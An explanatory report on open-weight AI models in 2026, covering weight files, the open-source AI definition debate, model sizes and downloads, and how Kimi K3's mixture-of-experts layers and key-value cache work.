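# Open-Weight AI Models in 2026: Sizes, Hardware, Modification and Safety

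## What open weights are and how a model's size is counted

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training. Each one is the strength of a connection in a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and together they determine the model's output for a given input. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders use it by sending requests over the internet. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with over 100 expert contributors, lists DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 as open-weight and Anthropic's Claude 4 as closed. Some companies offer both kinds. OpenAI, whose GPT-5 is closed, released two open-weight models in August 2025.

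Most of the argument about open weights concerns language models, which take in text and continue it. These models vary widely in size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters for the Chinese company's largest open model. Other models have a few billion parameters or fewer and fit on a phone or a hobbyist's computer.

### What is in a weight file

Many developers publish their weights in safetensors, a format designed by Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts over two million models. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors*, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header. The header is readable text with one entry for each tensor, which is a block of numbers arranged in a grid. Each entry gives the tensor's name, the format of its numbers, its shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. The rest of the file contains the numbers themselves,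 packed without gaps. A tensor with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns holds 1,048,576 weights, and a large model contains many tensors.

The file contains no program. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the format was designed this way so that loading a file cannot run arbitrary code on the user's machine, as it can with Python's pickle, the older format that safetensors replaced. Because it contains no program, a weight file can only be used with software that follows the model's architecture (which tensors to apply, and in what order) and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, the words or parts of words that the model handles as units.

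### How a program turns weights into text

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, illustrates one step of text generation with the prompt "Every effort moves you". The tokenizer converts the prompt into a sequence of ID numbers. The program passes these through the network's layers, which produce a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, measuring how well that token would follow the prompt. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so each step yields about 160,000 scores. The program converts the scores into probabilities, then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the chosen token, say a comma, to the prompt and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the model produces a special end token, the answer reaches a length limit, or the surrounding application stops it.

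Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* divides text generation into two phases. In prefill, the program can process all the prompt's tokens together because they already exist. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Programs avoid some repeated computation by keeping intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory, in a key-value cache, but they still have to generate the tokens in order. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand consecutive steps, which is why a model's size affects the speed of its answers as well as the space it occupies.

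### What the holder of the file can do

A customer of a hosted service sees only the prompt and the answer, and the provider runs everything in between. The provider can log requests, block some of them, change the model overnight or retire it. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further for their own purposes, but the provider keeps the weights.

Someone who has the weights file can run the model on a machine they choose, without connecting to the developer. Private documents can stay in the building, and the user doesn't need a network. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone, even without a signal.

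The holder can also read every weight and every intermediate result, including the scores of the tokens that the program did not choose, though reading a weight does not mean understanding what it contributes. The holder can change the weights, too. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting a model to a minority language, to legal drafting or to medical note-taking. They add that the same access lets a person train away a model's refusals to help with harmful requests.

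Finally, anyone who has downloaded the file can keep it. A site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy of a model, which puts the model out of reach of many casual users, but no one can delete the copies people have already made. This reassures businesses that depend on a particular model. It is also a serious problem when a developer discovers a dangerous flaw after release, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

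Downloaded weights are only part of a product, however. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Anyone who downloads weights has to supply the other parts or do without them, and needs a computer large enough to run the model.

### Open weights and open source

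People often call any downloadable model "open source". For most of them the description is wrong, at least by the standard of the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the usual definition of open-source software and has since written one for AI. Under that definition anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. These freedoms would be hollow if people lacked the materials to exercise them, so the definition also requires the developer to provide:

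- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system;
- the complete code that the developer used to prepare the data, train the system and run it;
- the parameters, on terms that the Initiative approves.

A developer cannot avoid the first two requirements by applying the label to the weights alone, because the definition explicitly sets the same conditions for "open source weights".

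Hardly any prominent release meets these conditions. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe. The definition to check this finding against is the Initiative's AI definition, because the ten-point list Mozilla prints beside the result is the Initiative's older software definition, which has no requirement about training data.

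The standard is demanding, but some models have met it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that volunteers tested existing models against the definition, and that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both. The Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

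Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence that the Initiative approves, but that this does not make them open-source AI. Even a permissive licence only governs what people may do with the files they receive, so the developer can still withhold others.

Some critics think the definition is too weak. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that training data is a neural network's source code because it programs the network, so a definition of open source that allows secret data makes no sense. The Initiative replies that the analogy fails because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data. It adds that the law may allow a hospital to train a model on patient records but forbid it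 to publish them, and that requiring every developer to release all data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. So the definition requires developers to share the data they can, say where others can find or buy data that is public or for sale, and describe the rest in detail.

The two sides have different activities in mind. Practice supports the Initiative on altering a finished model, since people routinely fine-tune open-weight models without having seen the original data. Schneier's case is stronger for finding out what a model learned from, or rebuilding it without a suspect source, because a description of the data can leave out what an auditor is looking for. The dispute makes little practical difference for most open-weight models, because their developers publish neither the data nor an adequate description of it.

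### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses essentially all its weights for every token, so a single number is nearly enough to describe its size. A mixture-of-experts model, such as Kimi K3, contains many sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model has two sizes. Raschka defines total parameters as a count that includes every expert in the file, and active parameters as a count of only the selected experts and the shared parts of the model that run for that token.

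Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, or 3.7 per cent of the total. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, or 1.8 per cent. The share of active parameters is higher because every token also passes through parts of the model that the router does not choose, including two experts.

The total parameter count determines how much the owner has to store, since the next token may need any of the experts. The active count is a rough guide to the arithmetic for each token. Raschka warns that a mixture of experts will not necessarily match the speed or memory use of a dense model whose size equals its active count. Kimi K3, for example, has 104 billion active parameters but needs far more memory than a dense model of that size, because all 2.8 trillion of its weights have to be stored.

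### How much space the weights take

The storage rule needs only the total number of parameters and the number of bits that each one occupies. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for released models, a model with 2 billion parameters takes 2 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes (GB). Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, which reduces the model's size proportionally but loses some accuracy.

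| Total parameters | 16 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

The smaller model fits on an ordinary phone at either precision. Even at 4 bits, the larger one needs many times the memory of a normal desktop computer. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI publishes in a 4-bit format, comes to about 1,400 GB by the same rule.

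Actual memory use is somewhat higher, because most 4-bit formats store scaling numbers alongside the weights and the key-value cache grows with the length of the text. Raschka also points out that poorly written software can briefly hold two copies of the weights while loading them. The rule therefore gives the minimum memory a model needs, which is often enough to show that a machine can't run it.

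### Why size is a poor measure of ability

Parameter counts became a shorthand for ability because for years the two rose together. Bengio and colleagues attribute most earlier progress to larger models trained on more data with more computing power. But model size, data and computing power all grew at the same time, so this history gives little reason to credit size in particular. They report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from training methods that developers apply after the initial training and from extra computation when the model is used.

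A model can only learn what its training contains, so developers who want it to know less about a dangerous subject can filter that subject out of the data beforehand. This changes the model's abilities but not its size. Later training can also change a model's abilities by changing the values of its weights, without necessarily adding any. One method, distillation, trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who used it to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. Architecture also affects a model's abilities. Moonshot AI claims that Kimi K3's design makes about 2.5 times better use of scale than its predecessor, Kimi K2, though this is the developer's own estimate.

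A model's performance also depends on how long it spends reasoning before it answers. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, sometimes at great length, which has brought especially large gains in mathematics, science and programming. Kimi K3 has three reasoning settings (low, high and max), and Moonshot AI obtained all its published scores at max. Access to tools can matter just as much. In the company's tests, which used the same weights throughout, the model scored 43.5 per cent on HLE-Full, a benchmark of very hard questions, without tools and 56.0 per cent with them. On ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles, its score rose from 23 to 41 per cent when it could run Python code.

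Size still matters. In Mozilla's comparison of models by the hardware they need, the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top model on an index that combines many benchmarks, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it. A large model can store more than a small one, which probably improves its performance. But the models also differ in their data, their training and their developers' budgets, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from the number of parameters.

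## The sizes released in 2026

Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable open-weight models released between mid-June and mid-July 2026. They range from a voice model with 556 million parameters to Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, which has 952 billion, or about 1,700 times as many. Less than two weeks after Inkling came out, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which is nearly three times as large.

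Most of the figures in the table below come from Raschka, who keeps a list of 94 sparse models, meaning models that use only part of their weights for each token. The list runs from DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to Amazon's Ergo on 1 December 2026. It leaves out Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model, whose sizes come from *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a page by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. T stands for trillion and B for billion. Many model names include both the total and active parameter counts. For example, "35B-A3B" means about 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. The two OpenAI models date from 2025 and are included for comparison.

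| Model | Developer | Country | Date | Total | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 4 Nov 2026 | 2.8T | 104B |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 27 Jul 2026 | 2.8T | 104B |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | China | preview 19 Jul 2026 | 2.4T | 95B |
| LongCat-2.5 | Meituan | China | 2 Nov 2026 | 1.6T | 48B |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | China | 24 Apr 2026 | 1.6T | 49B |
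| Ergo | Amazon | US | 1 Dec 2026 | 1.1T | 55B |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 21 Sep 2026 | 1.02T | 42B |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | France | 29 Oct 2026 | 1T | 52B |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | US | 15 Jul 2026 | 975B | 41B |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | US | 15 Oct 2026 | 816B | 42B |
| Hy4 | Tencent | China | 20 Nov 2026 | 770B | 49B |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | 17 Jun 2026 | 744B | 40B |
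| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | China | 10 Sep 2026 | 552B | 16B |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | US | 4 Jun 2026 | 550B | 55B |
| Command A+ | Cohere | Canada | 20 May 2026 | 218B | 25B |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | China | 26 Aug 2026 | 125B | 6B |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | US | 4 Aug 2025 | 117B | 5.1B |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | Alibaba | China | 15 Apr 2026 | 35B | 3B |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Google | US | 2 Apr 2026 | 25.2B | 3.8B |
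| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | US | 4 Aug 2025 | 21B | 3.6B |
| ZAYA1-8B | Zyphra | US | 6 May 2026 | 8.4B | 0.76B |
| LFM2.5 8B-A1B | Liquid AI | US | 28 May 2026 | 8.3B | 1.5B |

DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was the largest model in Raschka's list at the end of June. He lists seven releases from the first half of 2026 with a trillion parameters or more, all from Chinese companies: three versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, two of Ant Group's Ling, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and V4-Pro. The largest American model was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, at roughly a third of V4-Pro's size.

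By 1 December the list had gained seven more models of at least a trillion parameters, or eight counting Qwen3.8. Mistral AI and Amazon had both released models of this size. Meta had returned with a model twice as large as Llama 4 Maverick, its 400-billion-parameter model from April 2025.

The evidence that anyone can download these models is stronger for some than for others. Moonshot AI states on its *Kimi K3* page that it has released the full weights. The Artificial Analysis comparison includes only models whose weights can be downloaded, among them K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8, Hy4 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Tunguz (2026) records only that Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 on 19 July, and Alibaba may have published the weights well after that. The figures for Ergo, LongCat-2.5 and Mistral Large 4 come from Raschka's gallery, which describes how models are built, so anyone planning to use one of them should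 check the developer's own page first.

### Why published sizes disagree

Sources often give different sizes for the same model. Raschka gives Inkling 975 billion parameters and GLM-5.2 744 billion, while Hugging Face gives them 952 billion and 753 billion. Gaps of one or two per cent hardly matter to someone choosing a computer, and they can arise because one count includes a minor component that the other omits. For Tencent's Hy4, for example, Raschka counts 770 billion parameters in the main network and mentions a separate draft module of 3.3 billion, a small network that guesses upcoming tokens to speed up writing. Together they come to about 773 billion, close to the 774 billion that Artificial Analysis lists.

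Lookup tables cause much larger gaps. A lookup table stores a row of numbers for each of a great many short token sequences. When one of these sequences appears in the text, the program fetches its row instead of calculating it, so the table takes up a lot of space but adds very little arithmetic. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters in its core, 51 billion in a lookup table and 4 billion in a module that predicts several tokens at once. Raschka reports only the 125 billion in the core, while Artificial Analysis reports the total of 180 billion.

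DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has an even larger table, with 196 billion parameters on top of a main network of 552 billion. Artificial Analysis lists the model at 552 billion, so its chart excludes the table for DeepSeek's model but includes it for Alibaba's, which makes the two look closer in size than they are. With the table, DeepSeek's model has about 748 billion parameters, as many as GLM-5.2. A table can move a model from one size class to another. Tencent's Hy4-flash has 155.5 billion parameters without its table and 219 billion with it, and Tencent uses the larger number in the model's name.

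Storage estimates have to include the table. DeepSeek's, for example, would take up another 98 GB at 4 bits per weight. The count without the table gives a closer estimate of the arithmetic per token.

Active parameter counts are also hard to compare across models. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each token it generates but only 8 billion for each token in the prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini passes each token through its middle layers more than once, so it uses 3.4 billion different weights but does as much computation as if it used 5.4 billion once each. The active count for Marin Mochi, an American research model, excludes the embeddings, which are the rows of numbers that represent individual tokens.

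### How the largest open model grew

DeepSeek V3, released on 26 December 2024, had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active. Moonshot AI released a larger model, Kimi K2, on 10 July 2025 and offers the weights on its Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K2* (2025). K2's size is usually given as 1 trillion parameters. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the unrounded counts as 1.04 trillion total and 32.6 billion active, so K2 was more than 50% larger than V3 but used fewer parameters for each token. DeepSeek retook the lead in size with V4-Pro in April 2026, and Moonshot AI released K3 three months later.

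In nineteen months, the size of the largest open model rose by a factor of 4.2 and its active parameter count by a factor of 2.8. Its size therefore doubled about every nine months, but projecting this rate forward would be a mistake, because the calculation rests on four models from two companies and the growth came in jumps. No model in Raschka's list exceeded K2 by more than a few per cent for over nine months, and no open model has exceeded K3 since July.

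Sizes jump partly because developers usually keep a model's size fixed through several versions. Moonshot AI released K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code between January and June 2026, all with K2's one trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. Z.ai did the same with GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, and K3.1 Pro has the same parameter counts as K3. Further training on existing weights costs much less than training a larger network from scratch. A company's largest size is therefore a better guide to when it last trained a new network than to when it last improved one.

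Developers kept releasing smaller models as the largest ones grew. Of the 74 sparse models from 2026 in Raschka's list, 14 have at least a trillion parameters, 31 have between 200 billion and a trillion, and 22 have between 20 and 130 billion. In November, DatologyAI and Thinking Machines Lab each released a model with around 30 billion parameters.

### Who releases which sizes

In almost every one of the first seven months of 2026, the largest Chinese release was bigger than anything from an American lab, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The largest Chinese model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai published almost nothing below 70 billion, while Alibaba and Tencent covered the full range of sizes.

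Companies used to release small models first and larger ones later. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article on the same report, Hugging Face connects the move away from this to better quantization tools. If other people can quickly shrink a large model to fit on local machines, its developer has less reason to release a small one first. This is plausible for models of a few hundred billion parameters, but it explains less about K3, which is far too large for an ordinary local machine even at 4 bits per weight.

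The largest original American model stayed below 130 billion parameters in at most four of the seven months. The article counts five, with Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling as the exceptions, but it omits the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, which the American start-up Arcee AI began releasing on 27 January, as Raschka notes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Even so, most American releases above 100 billion parameters in those months were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, quantized, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new models, more than any other organisation, and many of these serve to show off the companies' own hardware. The number of uploads is therefore a poor guide to who can train a large model. AMD, for example, uploaded many converted copies of very large models but no original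 one of that size.

Raschka lists seven American models from 2026 with between 200 billion and a trillion parameters, and five of them came out after June: Inkling, Inkling 2 Small, Muse Spark Open, Marin Mochi and a 501-billion-parameter model from the start-up Reflection. Amazon then released Ergo, which has more than a trillion parameters. Chinese companies still made at least 19 of the 31 models between 200 billion and a trillion parameters, as well as the five largest models in the table. The rest come from other countries, including South Korea (Upstage's Solar Open 2), Russia (Sber's GigaChat 4) and Canada (Cohere's Command A+).

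Chinese companies have no such lead among models with 20 to 130 billion parameters. Raschka lists 22 models from 2026 in this range. Nvidia and the coding company poolside released three each, India's Sarvam released two, and Alibaba, Ant Group and Meituan released four between them. These are the largest models that an individual might reasonably own the hardware to run. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, reports that poolside's Laguna S 2.1, with 118 billion parameters, attracted a lot of attention because it fits on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer.

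Only three of the 74 models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, because Raschka's list covers sparse models and small models are often dense. The list omits Google's Gemma 4 E2B and most models with under a billion parameters. His article on the releases of January and February includes some small models, such as the 3-billion-parameter Nanbeige 4.1 and Cohere's Tiny Aya. The two sparse models in this class in the table need little computation for each token. ZAYA1-8B, for example, stores 8.4 billion parameters and uses 760 million of them for each token.

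### Which sizes people download

Hugging Face (2026) claimed in the announcement of its summer report, *The State of Open Models*, that small models "still dominate real-world usage". The AI Wire reports that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads in the site's history, and models with more than 100 billion for 1 per cent. 华尔街见闻 adds that these shares cover only models whose size is known. Models between those sizes account for the remaining 16 per cent or so, and they include most of the chat models that fit on a personal computer.

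In an earlier count, *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face also found that small models accounted for most downloads, with 92 per cent going to models under a billion parameters. That count covered only the 50 most downloaded publishers, which had about 80 per cent of the site's downloads, so the difference between 92 and 83 per cent is not evidence that small models' share is falling.

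Some of the most popular of these small models cannot hold a conversation. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is an old model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, so that a search program can find other sentences with a similar meaning. The site recorded 1.55 billion downloads of it in seven months of 2026, or about 7 million a day. The fifteen notable releases from June and July had fewer than that in 30 days, 4.3 million in total.

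Small models lead the all-time download totals partly because they have had more time to accumulate downloads. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026. But age can't explain why all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has had over a billion downloads this year. Software developers built it into their products long ago, and those products still download it.

Small language models are also popular. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with between 0.6 and 7 billion parameters. Downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 exceeded 500 million in the same year.

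New models do much better on likes, which users give by clicking a button on a model's page. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026) followed up the summer survey on 30 November. It found, according to a Chinese news account (凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告*, 2026), that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gained more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the site. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 had collected 5,156 over several years by the time of the summer survey. Only one model appeared in both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded.

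Downloads are also concentrated in a small share of models. By the end of July the site had 2.96 million public models, and 1.5 per cent of them accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that, among the top 3,000, the first model had 255 million downloads and the last had about 71,000. Any average across the site therefore depends heavily on a few models.

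### What a download count measures

Hugging Face counts requests for certain model files as downloads. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, a Spanish-language news article, explains from the site's documentation that the count does not identify separate users. One person can download a model many times, an automated test can download it again after every code change, and some file formats cause double counting. The total also doesn't show whether anyone used the model after downloading it.

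These problems inflate the figures for small models more than for large ones, because a program can download a small file every few minutes without anyone noticing, while someone would probably notice repeated downloads of 1,400 GB.

The count, by contrast, does not capture most use of large models. Few people own a machine that can run K3.1 Pro, so most users send their requests to a company that does, and Artificial Analysis lists more than a dozen companies that offer the model. A host can download the weights once and serve any number of customers. The AI Wire repeats Hugging Face's warning that its data do not cover hosted use, private installations or market share. That warning weakens the company's claim about real-world usage, because the 83 per cent is a share of file requests, and a request for a search component may lead to less work than one copy of K3 does in an hour.

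Comparisons between companies need the same caution. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026) reports over 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Counting errors alone can't easily explain a lead that large. But Qwen comes in hundreds of versions, many small, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone had half as many downloads as the whole Qwen family.

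The number of tokens each model reads and writes would be a better measure of use. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists download figures alongside daily token totals from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to companies that host models. Those totals include some of the hosted use that download figures miss, but not the use of models on private machines.

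## How a trillion-parameter model uses only part of itself for each token

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and represents each token as 7,168 numbers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes the token by itself. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts layer as one that replaces this network with a router and a set of experts. K3 does this in 92 of its 93 layers, and each of those 92 has its own router and 896 experts.

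### One token through an expert layer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GC-MoE K3*, set out the calculation that K3 performs in each of these layers:

1. The router multiplies the token's 7,168 numbers by a grid of weights to get one score for each of the 896 experts, and squashes each score to a value between 0 and 1.
2. It adds a small correction, or bias, to each expert's score and selects the 16 experts with the highest totals.
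3. It discards the biases and divides each of the 16 original scores by their sum, which gives 16 weightings that add up to 1.
4. The 16 experts process the token. The program multiplies each output by its weighting and adds the results.
5. Two shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router selects, process it as well, and the program adds their outputs to the total.

Leaving out some rescaling, the formula is:

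output = a₁f₁(x) + a₂f₂(x) + … + a₁₆f₁₆(x) + g₁(x) + g₂(x)

aᵢ = sᵢ ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆)

Here x is the token, f₁ to f₁₆ are the selected experts, s₁ to s₁₆ are their original scores, and g₁ and g₂ are the shared experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two. If the scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 and all biases are zero, the router selects the first and third, with weightings of 0.6 and 0.4. If the fourth expert has a bias of 0.4, its total rises to 0.7 and it displaces the third. The weightings still come from the original scores, now 0.9 and 0.3, which give 0.75 and 0.25. The bias affects which experts run but not how much a selected expert's score counts.

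K3 compresses each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the 16 selected experts, then expands their combined output back to full size. The router and the shared experts still use all 7,168 numbers. This design comes from *LatentMoE* (2026), which identifies traffic between processors as one of the main bottlenecks in earlier expert models. A large model's experts are spread across many processors, so the model has to send each token to the processors that hold its experts, and halving the token's size halves that traffic. It also halves the size of each expert, so the same storage holds twice as many.

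The numbers passing through the longer chain of multiplications tended to grow uncontrollably during training, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a summary of Moonshot AI's technical report. Moonshot AI therefore rescales the experts' combined output and, inside each expert, uses a function that levels off at 100.

### Keeping the experts equally busy

The router and the experts learn together, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Without intervention, the router tends to send tokens to the same few experts. An expert that happens to do slightly better early on receives more tokens, so it gets more training, improves further and receives even more tokens. *Latent Prototype Routing* (Yang, 2025) reports severe imbalance in current models and shows a Qwen3 model in which a few experts run much more often than the others.

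Imbalance wastes parameters, because an expert that almost never runs takes up as much memory as one that runs often. It also wastes time when the experts are on different processors, because a layer can't finish until the busiest processor does, leaving the others idle.

One way to balance the load across experts is to add a penalty for imbalance to the quantity that training minimises. A heavy penalty distorts training and a light one achieves little, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that the penalty becomes very hard to tune with 896 experts. DeepSeek V3 instead adjusted each expert's bias by a fixed amount, up if the expert had too few tokens and down if it had too many. Neurohive points out that this step size also needs tuning by hand, because small steps correct the imbalance slowly and large ones make the load swing back and forth.

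Moonshot AI's method, Quantile Balancing, calculates the bias directly. If 896 experts share the work equally and each token goes to 16 of them, each expert should receive 16/896 of the tokens, or about 1.8%. For each expert, the method measures how far the expert's score is above or below the cut-off for selection on each token, then finds the bias that would put the right share of tokens above the cut-off. In Neurohive's illustration, with eight tokens and four experts, the loads go from 4, 3, 1 and 0 tokens to 2 each. Changing one expert's bias affects the others, so the loads take a few training steps to settle.

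Moonshot AI also copies some of the busy experts onto other processors during training, so that every processor handles exactly the same number of tokens. Neither measure guarantees balance once the model is in use. Tim Rots, a programmer who rebuilt the architecture from the technical report on *Kimi K3*, notes that the biases stay frozen after training. A company whose customers mostly send code may well find some experts much busier than others.

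### Where Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters come from

K3's active share of parameters, 3.7 per cent, is about twice the share of routed experts that it runs, and the dimensions that Li and colleagues give show why. Each routed expert contains three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, about 33 million weights. With 896 routed experts in each of 92 layers, they hold 2.72 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. The 16 that run in each layer for a given token hold 49 billion across all the layers. The shared experts, which run for every token, add 12 billion. Each is twice as large as a routed expert because it works on the uncompressed token.

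Rots's reconstruction has 2.778 trillion parameters, of which 104.1 billion are active, both within 0.1 per cent of Moonshot AI's figures. The two counts include the same roughly 43 billion parameters outside the experts. Most of these are in attention, and the others include the routers, the compression steps, the one dense layer and the vocabulary.

| Part of Kimi K3 | Stored | Used for each token |
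|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,723B | 49B |
| Shared experts | 12B | 12B |
| Everything else | 43B | 43B |
| Total | 2,778B | 104B |

More than half of the active parameters therefore belong to parts that run for every token. Before Moonshot AI published the active count, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated it at 50 billion, which is 2.8 trillion × 16/896. That estimate would be correct if the model consisted only of routed experts.

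K3 selects a smaller share of its experts for each token than Kimi K2, which selects 8 of 384, or 2.1 per cent. But K3's overall active share is higher, at 3.7 per cent against about 3.2, because a larger part of the model runs for every token. That part has 55 billion parameters in K3, or 2 per cent of the model, compared with about 11 billion in K2, or 1 per cent, as calculated from K2's published totals.

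### What this saves in computation

For each token, the program multiplies a number by each active weight and adds the product to a running sum, which makes about two operations per weight. K3 therefore needs about 208 billion operations per token, plus some for attention that depend on the length of the text. A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need 5.6 trillion, or 27 times as many. The saving also applies to training, which processes trillions of tokens.

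The saving in time is smaller, since the processors also have to fetch the experts' weights from memory and send tokens to one another. Li and colleagues at Alibaba measured how long a single K3-shaped expert layer takes on Nvidia's GB200 processors, using made-up inputs. With the experts spread over 32 processors, their software took 128 microseconds for two tokens per processor and 240 microseconds for 128 tokens per processor. Sixty-four times as many tokens took less than twice as long, so arithmetic can't have taken up most of the time in the smaller run. They saved time by running the shared experts while the tokens for the routed ones were still in transit. Across 24 configurations, their version was on average 13 per cent faster than a reference version modelled on SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

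### The memory of earlier tokens

Routing does nothing about the second cost, which comes from attention. For each token, an attention layer calculates a key, a list of numbers that later tokens can match against, and a value, a list that holds the information to pass on. A new token produces a query. The program compares the query with every earlier key and mixes the earlier values in proportion to how well their keys match. It does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries. The keys and values are the intermediate results that the program keeps in the key-value cache. For standard attention, the size of the cache is:

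bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for the key and the value that each head stores. All users of a server share the weights, but each conversation has its own cache, which grows with every token. The program has to read the cache to write each token, so a large cache slows the answer down.

K3 accepts texts of up to 1,048,576 tokens and has 96 attention heads. If all 93 of its layers used standard attention, with 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, each token would add 4.6 megabytes to the cache. A text of the maximum length would need 4,800 GB, more than three times the size of K3's weights at 4 bits each. No developer builds a model this way, so the table below applies the usual methods of shrinking the cache to a model of K3's shape. The window length and the width of the compressed row are examples,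 not K3's settings.

| Attention design, 93 layers | Cache for 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|
| A separate key and value for each of 96 heads | 4,793 GB |
| 8 key-value heads, shared by all 96 query heads | 399 GB |
| 8 key-value heads in 24 layers; the other 69 keep only the last 4,096 tokens | 104 GB |
| One compressed row of 512 numbers per token in every layer | 100 GB |
| One compressed row of 512 numbers in 24 layers; fixed-size memory in the other 69 | 26 GB |

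### How the 2026 models reduce the cache

Grouped-query attention, the second design in the table, lets several query heads share the same keys and values. Many open models use some form of it. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, for example, has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads in the layers that attend to the whole text.

**Latent compression** goes further by storing one short row of numbers per token in each layer and deriving the keys and values for all the heads from it. DeepSeek introduced this method, called multi-head latent attention, and K2 and K3 use it too. A.X K2, a South Korean model, uses it to save cache memory on long texts (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). The compression loses some information, but the model trains with it from the start and can learn to keep what it needs.

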